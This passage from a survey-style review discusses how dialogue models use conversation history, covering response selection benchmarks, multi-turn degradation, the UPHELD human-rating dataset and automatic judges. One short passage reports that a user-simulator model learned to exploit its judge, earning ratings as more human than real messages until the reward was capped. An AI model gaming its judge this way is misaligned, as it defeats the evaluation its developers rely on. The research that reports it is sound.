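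In a crowded chat room, the response may not answer the final turn. *Multi-turn Response Selection using Dialogue Dependency Relations* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three speakers. A asks how to make Ubuntu start faster, while C has a problem with a startup menu. A says he has no idea what some files are for, then C says his own problem is solved and thanks everyone. The next message explains the files to A. A model that gave most weight to the final turn, C's thanks, would favor a reply such as "you're welcome".

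Jia and colleagues therefore split each history into threads:

1. A parser predicts which earlier turn each turn replies to.
2. The program deletes the links in which the parser has little confidence.
3. Starting from each turn that nobody answered, the program follows the links back to the beginning. The turns along the way form one thread.
4. It keeps up to four threads, starting with the one that ends nearest to the response.

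The model turns each thread into vectors and gives more weight to the threads that match the candidate. The table shows results on a competition dataset of conversations among several people, with 100 candidates per item. Scores are R100@1 percentages, so random guessing would get 1%.

| History given to the model | R100@1 |
|---|---|
| The whole history as one text | 32.5 |
| Nearest thread only | 29.4 |
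| Two threads | 32.0 |
| Three threads | 33.1 |
| Four threads | 33.5 |
| Four blocks of consecutive turns | 33.2 |

Keeping only the nearest thread lowered performance by three points, so some responses depend on turns outside it. However, threads in this dataset average about 25 turns, so this removes much less context than keeping only the final turn.

The gain from the reply links themselves is doubtful. The program kept the last 360 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each thread, and the whole history counted as a single thread. A model given four threads could therefore receive up to four times as much text as one given the "whole" history. Splitting the history into four blocks of consecutive turns, which gives the same advantage without reply links, produced 0.7 points of the one-point gain. The parser also made many mistakes, with an F1 score of about 70 out of 100.

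In conversations between two people, threads rarely branch, and the benefit of using them was uneven. On the second version of the Ubuntu corpus, R10@1 was 83.8% with threads and 83.6% for the comparable model without them. On a smaller competition set of two-person chats, threads raised the score from 70.9% to 73.3%.

None of these experiments fully shows whether selection models give too much weight to the final turn. The best evidence suggests that BERT does not, since Whang and colleagues found that it often selected lines copied from anywhere in the history.

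### Large language models and their own earlier replies

Recent experiments on conversation histories have mostly used large language models that write their own answers. In *MT-Eval*, Kwan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on 1,170 multi-turn queries and on single-turn versions of the same queries. Most did much worse on the multi-turn versions. The main factors were how far back the relevant content was and whether an error in one answer carried over to the next.

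*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) spreads a single instruction over several turns. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the conversational version, a simulated user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for his snowball fight, then gives the other facts one message at a time. The study covered 15 models and six tasks, including programming, arithmetic and summarizing documents.

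Performance fell by 39% on average when the models received the instruction in pieces over several messages. When they received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording did not cause the drop. Performance fell even with only two turns. The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same problem more than doubled.

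Repeating all the facts in the final turn recovered only part of the lost performance, though it should have recovered all of it if the models had relied on that turn. Laban and Hayashi tried this with two models on four of the tasks. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it got the list in a single message. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 50.4 to 66.5, compared with 84.4 for the list. The earlier turns therefore lowered each model's score even when the final turn contained everything it needed.

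The researchers trace much of this to the models' early answers. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess at missing information, and its later answers tend to build on those guesses.

The summarizing task also gives a fairly direct measure of how much weight the models gave each turn. The simulated user introduced two documents per turn, and the model updated its summary each time, with citations. Because the documents came in random order, an even spread would give each turn about 12.5% of the citations. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn and 8% each to those from the second and third. The models gave extra weight to the first and final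 turns, at the expense of the middle ones. The effect was typically weaker in the more capable models.

Huang and colleagues found that earlier replies caused similar trouble in real chat logs with a newer model, GPT-5.2. A judge model flagged 14.3% of its replies as carrying over something wrong or unwanted from earlier ones. In one case, a user asked for code that used one plotting method and later asked for a different method, but the new code kept a setting from the first. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 flagged problems that they retested disappeared, so the length of the history was not the cause. This result is not very surprising, because the replacement also removed whatever the model had been carrying over.

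In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) removed the models' own replies from 48 of the arithmetic conversations and kept the user's messages. The share of problems solved rose from 69% to 90% for GPT-4o-mini, from 6% to 35% for Mistral-7B, a small open model, and from 85% to 96% for Llama-4 Scout. With 48 problems, the difference for Llama-4 Scout could be chance.

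Şenol's second experiment used conversations of 100 turns in which the model had to keep track of something that kept changing, such as the stock in several warehouses. The questions stayed equally hard throughout. When models saw the whole conversation so far, their accuracy fell from about 60% at the start to about 10% by the twentieth turn. Replacing the history with a short, correct summary of the current state kept accuracy 52 to 59 points higher. Contradictions between the steps within an answer seldom increased, and repeated answers to the same question became more alike. A reply can therefore be coherent in itself even when the model has lost track of the conversation, so measuring coherence one reply at a time can miss the failure. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, and current models would probably stay accurate for longer.

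### What carries over to selection

Models had trouble in these experiments mainly because they built on their own earlier wrong answers, which most selection benchmarks don't include. In Ubuntu, Douban and MuTual, for example, people wrote the histories. In a working chatbot that selects its replies, like the one Hedayatnia and colleagues studied, the history would include the model's own wrong answers. A model could therefore score well on a selection benchmark and still go wrong in a conversation that it had partly written.

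Uneven weighting of turns is more likely to carry over to response selection, because it depends on where information appears, not on who wrote it. The size of the effect there is unknown. Measuring it would require testing a current model on a benchmark with distractors that only an early or middle turn rules out, then comparing results by the position of that turn.

Methods that shorten the history are also a concern, because they resemble the selection networks that discard turns. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) tested how much of a long history a model needs to take account of a user's preferences. With the most relevant 5% of the text, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.4%, the same as with the full history, and GPT-5.6-terra scored 40.6%, 2.8 points below its full-history score. A version that contained only the right passages scored higher than the full history, so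 irrelevant text did some harm.

The shortened histories failed on one kind of item, in which a user stated a preference and later asked the assistant to forget it. On these items, search-based selection scored 16.7 points below the full history, and summaries scored 33.3 points below it. The shortened histories tended to include the preference but omit the request to forget it.

A selection network that filters turns by their relevance to the final one could make a similar mistake with Ana and Ben. Ana's last question is about booking for seven o'clock. The filter could keep Ben's message about finishing work at six, which is relevant to that question, and drop his earlier remark about giving up meat, which is not. The remaining history would then contain no reason to reject the beef curry.

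## Next turns written by people and by language models

Current language models write fluent replies that stay on topic, so a response selection test could use their replies as the wrong candidates alongside the turn that a person wrote. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, collected both kinds of turn and had people rate them instead of ranking them. The ratings show what such a test would measure.

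Professional writers hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork wrote conversations between a user and an assistant about everyday tasks, such as cancelling a subscription or following a recipe. The researchers then hid a turn, gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it write the missing turn. The nine models included GPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, DeepSeek v3, Kimi K2.5 and a version of Llama 3.1 that the researchers had trained on some of the writers' conversations. They left those conversations out of the comparison.

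They also added two controls. In one, GPT-4o reworded the human turn. The other was a random completion.

Annotators saw the history, the human turn and one other candidate, without knowing who had written either. They gave three ratings:

- **Content:** how far the candidate conveys the same information as the human turn, from 1 to 5.
- **Style:** whether the two turns sound like the same person, as 1, 3 or 5.
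- **Reasonableness:** whether the candidate is a reasonable way to continue the conversation, as 1 or 5. The human turn plays no part in this rating.

The dataset, UPHELD, has 800 conversations with 9,203 turns. Five annotators judged each of 30,715 candidates, almost 154,000 judgments in all. They often disagreed, with an average kappa of 0.33.

### The two controls

Annotators gave the reworded human turns the highest marks and the random completions the lowest, and they agreed most on these two types. Some of the printed examples are evidently random completions. A user who wants to make a pizza from inedible Italian ingredients gets the reply "flower arranging. That's a real course?" A student torn between business and film school gets "can't you just call her and ask?"

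All nine models scored well above 80% of the maximum for reasonableness. Annotators gave a turn 5 if it was reasonable and 1 if it was not, so a model whose turns are reasonable in a share p of judgments scores 0.2 + 0.8p of the maximum. A score of 80% therefore means that annotators accepted the model's turns in 75% of judgments.

Random distractors therefore test for a kind of mistake that even GPT-3.5 seldom made in its own replies. The random completions may also be easy to spot without the conversation history. Four of the five completions in the paper's appendix that are evidently random start with a lower-case letter, while the writers' turns start with capitals.

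### Acceptable replies as wrong answers

Putting the models' turns on a candidate list and counting only the human turn as correct would create many false negatives. In one UPHELD conversation, a user wants a trainer who is available on Thursdays. The human writer names two trainers and offers to show their profiles, while the model asks where the user is located, and both replies are sensible.

Suppose an item has the human turn and three model-written turns, and each model-written turn is acceptable with probability 0.75. By the topic-matcher formula, a model that recognized every acceptable reply and guessed among them would be right 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among all four. To do better, it would have to recognize which reply a person wrote.

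Subasic and colleagues argue that their conversations leave less room for different answers than open chat does. They had GPT-4o answer 100 UPHELD turns and 100 open-ended questions twice each. GPT-4o judged that the two answers had similar content for 93% of the UPHELD turns and 74% of the open-ended questions. But this mostly measures how consistently one model answers, and the ratings of the models' candidates suggest that the conversations do leave room for different answers. Annotators found 11 of the 16 candidates in the appendix reasonable, and rated seven of those 11 as sharing little or no content with the human turn.

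### Length and style as the new cue

Topic matching cannot separate candidates that are all on topic, but length and style often can. GPT-4o got lower ratings than the older GPT-3.5. Evaluators compared the two models on 60 turns where the ratings differed, and GPT-4o's turns tended to be wordier and less engaging. GPT-4o's rewordings of the human turn got the highest ratings of all, so its lower ratings probably had more to do with how much it said and what it chose to say than with its phrasing.

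The rating instructions also cap the content score at 3 out of 5 for a candidate that contains everything in the human turn but is wordier. In one example, a user asks how much money Janet has left. The human writer answers in one sentence, and the model reaches the same $3.50 in three numbered steps. The annotator called the model's reply reasonable but gave it 2 for content and 1 for style.

Training on the writers' conversations raised the Llama model's content and style scores by about 40%, to around the level of GPT-5 and DeepSeek v3. Reasonableness hardly differed between models, so much of what the Llama model learned was probably how these writers talk.

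People have trouble telling a model's message from a person's when the model has learned to imitate that person. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in effect ran a selection test with two candidates. Their 360 participants read a person's earlier messages and chose which of two new messages that person had written. The other message came from a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The table shows the percentage of times participants chose the model's message.

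| Training of the small model | Chats with an assistant | Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 49 | 41 |
| Then rewarded for matching the real message's content | 50 | 52 |
| Then rewarded when a judge took its message for the real one | 57 | 50 |

In chats, participants did no better than chance at telling the model from a person, and they did worse than chance against the last version. Much larger models without this training were easier to identify. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B tended to write long, hedged messages that sounded like an assistant, and a judge model rated them only slightly more human-like than the untrained small model.

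The true response may not be the most coherent candidate. Wang and colleagues had a judge model rate how closely each message engaged with the conversation and fitted the user. In chats, messages from Qwen3.5-397B and from the last version in the table scored higher than the real ones. Real users change the subject, as one did in an example where every model stuck to the assistant's previous reply. A model that selected for coherence could easily have chosen the wrong candidate there.

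### How well automatic judges matched people

Subasic and colleagues tested 12 automatic measures against the UPHELD ratings. The table gives the correlation with human ratings for some of them. The random forest combines the other measures using a set of decision trees trained on human ratings.

| Measure | Content | Style | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of sentence vectors | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
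| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Language model judge, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Language model judge, 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random forest | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Comparing sentence vectors did better than the language model judges on content. The judges' near-zero correlations with reasonableness are weak evidence against them, because their prompts mostly asked whether the candidate gave the same information as the human turn, not whether it was reasonable. Annotators also called nearly everything reasonable, which left little variation to predict. When the judge received the annotators' own instructions, its correlation with reasonableness was still only 0.08.

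The random forest did not transfer well to two other collections of conversations, where its correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.32. It had probably learned patterns specific to UPHELD. The yes-or-no judge matched the annotators' verdict in 93% of cases where all five agreed, and in about 76% where the most common rating had only two votes.

### Rating coherence directly

UPHELD's reasonableness rating is close to a coherence rating, but it mostly measures relevance. The instructions allow a high rating for any on-topic reply, even one completely different from the human turn. The researchers note that most models' replies pass even when they are inconsistent with the conversation history.

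King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, define coherence more fully. In their benchmark, a coding agent must fix a real software problem by talking to a simulated user, who knows the details but reveals them only in conversation. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, reads the whole dialogue and checks two things:

- **Local coherence:** each of the agent's turns follows logically from the messages before it, stays on task and is not redundant.
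- **Global coherence:** the agent's turns together lead toward a solution, which includes asking for missing details and ending the conversation properly.

An agent scores 3 if it meets both criteria, 2 if it meets only one, and 1 if it meets neither, so readers can't tell from a score of 2 which kind of coherence failed.

The researchers also rated 360 dialogues by hand, 30 for each of 12 combinations of model and agent. The kappa between their ratings and the judge's was 0.51 for coherence and 0.70 for naturalness. This kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, so it is not comparable with the kappas for Douban or UPHELD. The judge was better at comparing systems than at scoring single dialogues. Among the 51 pairs of systems whose human coherence ratings differed significantly, it picked the same winner as the human ratings in 84.3%.

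In one of their cases, each turn looks sensible but the conversation still fails. GPT-5 sent a user a long list of questions about a simple fault, and the user answered two. GPT-5 never returned to an unanswered question about how to handle improper inputs. It then wrote code that ignored such inputs when it should have raised an error. A selection test would probably miss this because it scores one turn at a time.

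Other work still treats coherence as staying on topic. In *Multi-Dimensional Prompt Chaining to Improve Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, Leong and Lee (2026) have small models check their own replies and try again, up to five times, if a reply fails. The prompt tells the model to judge whether the reply relates to the discussion or "seems off-topic". Its examples of incoherence are random turns from other conversations, though the paper also describes choosing them from incoherent replies that a language model wrote. An incoherent reply that stays on topic, like Ben's beef curry, would pass this check.

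An automatic evaluator rated Llama-2-7B's coherence 0.89 with the check and 0.77 when the researchers removed only that step. This gain is less convincing because they had used the same evaluator to choose the examples.

### Selection or rating

Once a response selection test has an answer key, scoring another model needs no new human work, though checking the distractors at the start can take a lot. Human ratings, by contrast, apply only to the replies that people rated. UPHELD has eleven sources of candidates, counting the controls, so adding a model at the same scale would take roughly 14,000 new judgments. An automatic judge removes most of that work, but people have to check the judge.

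Style can distort both methods. A model selecting a response can choose the candidate that sounds like a person, and a system being rated can learn what the judge rates highly. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that their model learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones, so they capped the reward at 5 on the judge's 7-point scale and penalized unusual lengths.

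Judges' preferences can also affect scores when no system was trained to exploit them. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, playing a user, made half as many concrete references per turn and still scored about as well on the judge's rubric. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, models' rubric scores rose almost linearly with the length of their answers. Longer answers may satisfy more of a rubric's requirements, but they are not better in general. On five of the six tasks that Laban and Hayashi studied, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with the longest.

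*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends hiding which model wrote a reply, rating content separately from readability, and adjusting for length. Comparing two replies side by side may also help, since *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) reports that model judges match people better when they compare replies than when they score them one at a time. But annotators in UPHELD's pilot studies struggled to rank two reasonable replies consistently, so a forced choice can add noise.

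UPHELD's first control suggests an easier way to control for style in response selection. If one model reworded the true response and also wrote the distractors, all the candidates would have much the same style. The high marks for reworded turns suggest that rewording would lose little meaning. The candidates would still need to be matched for length, and people would have to confirm that the distractors were wrong.

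Selection is also better at showing that a model ignored an early turn, if the list includes a distractor like Ben's beef curry, which only an early turn rules out. Ratings of ordinary conversations seldom show this because, as Huang and colleagues found, many messages make sense on their own.

Rating can catch mistakes that nobody thought to write as distractors, such as GPT-5's dropped question. King and Flanigan also tested the repaired software, and an agent can't pass those tests through writing style. When the simulated user stopped answering after the first message, GPT-5-mini solved 40% of the 50 problems instead of 68%, and GPT-5 solved 44% instead of 58%. The agents needed the user's answers, so the tests can show whether they used them.
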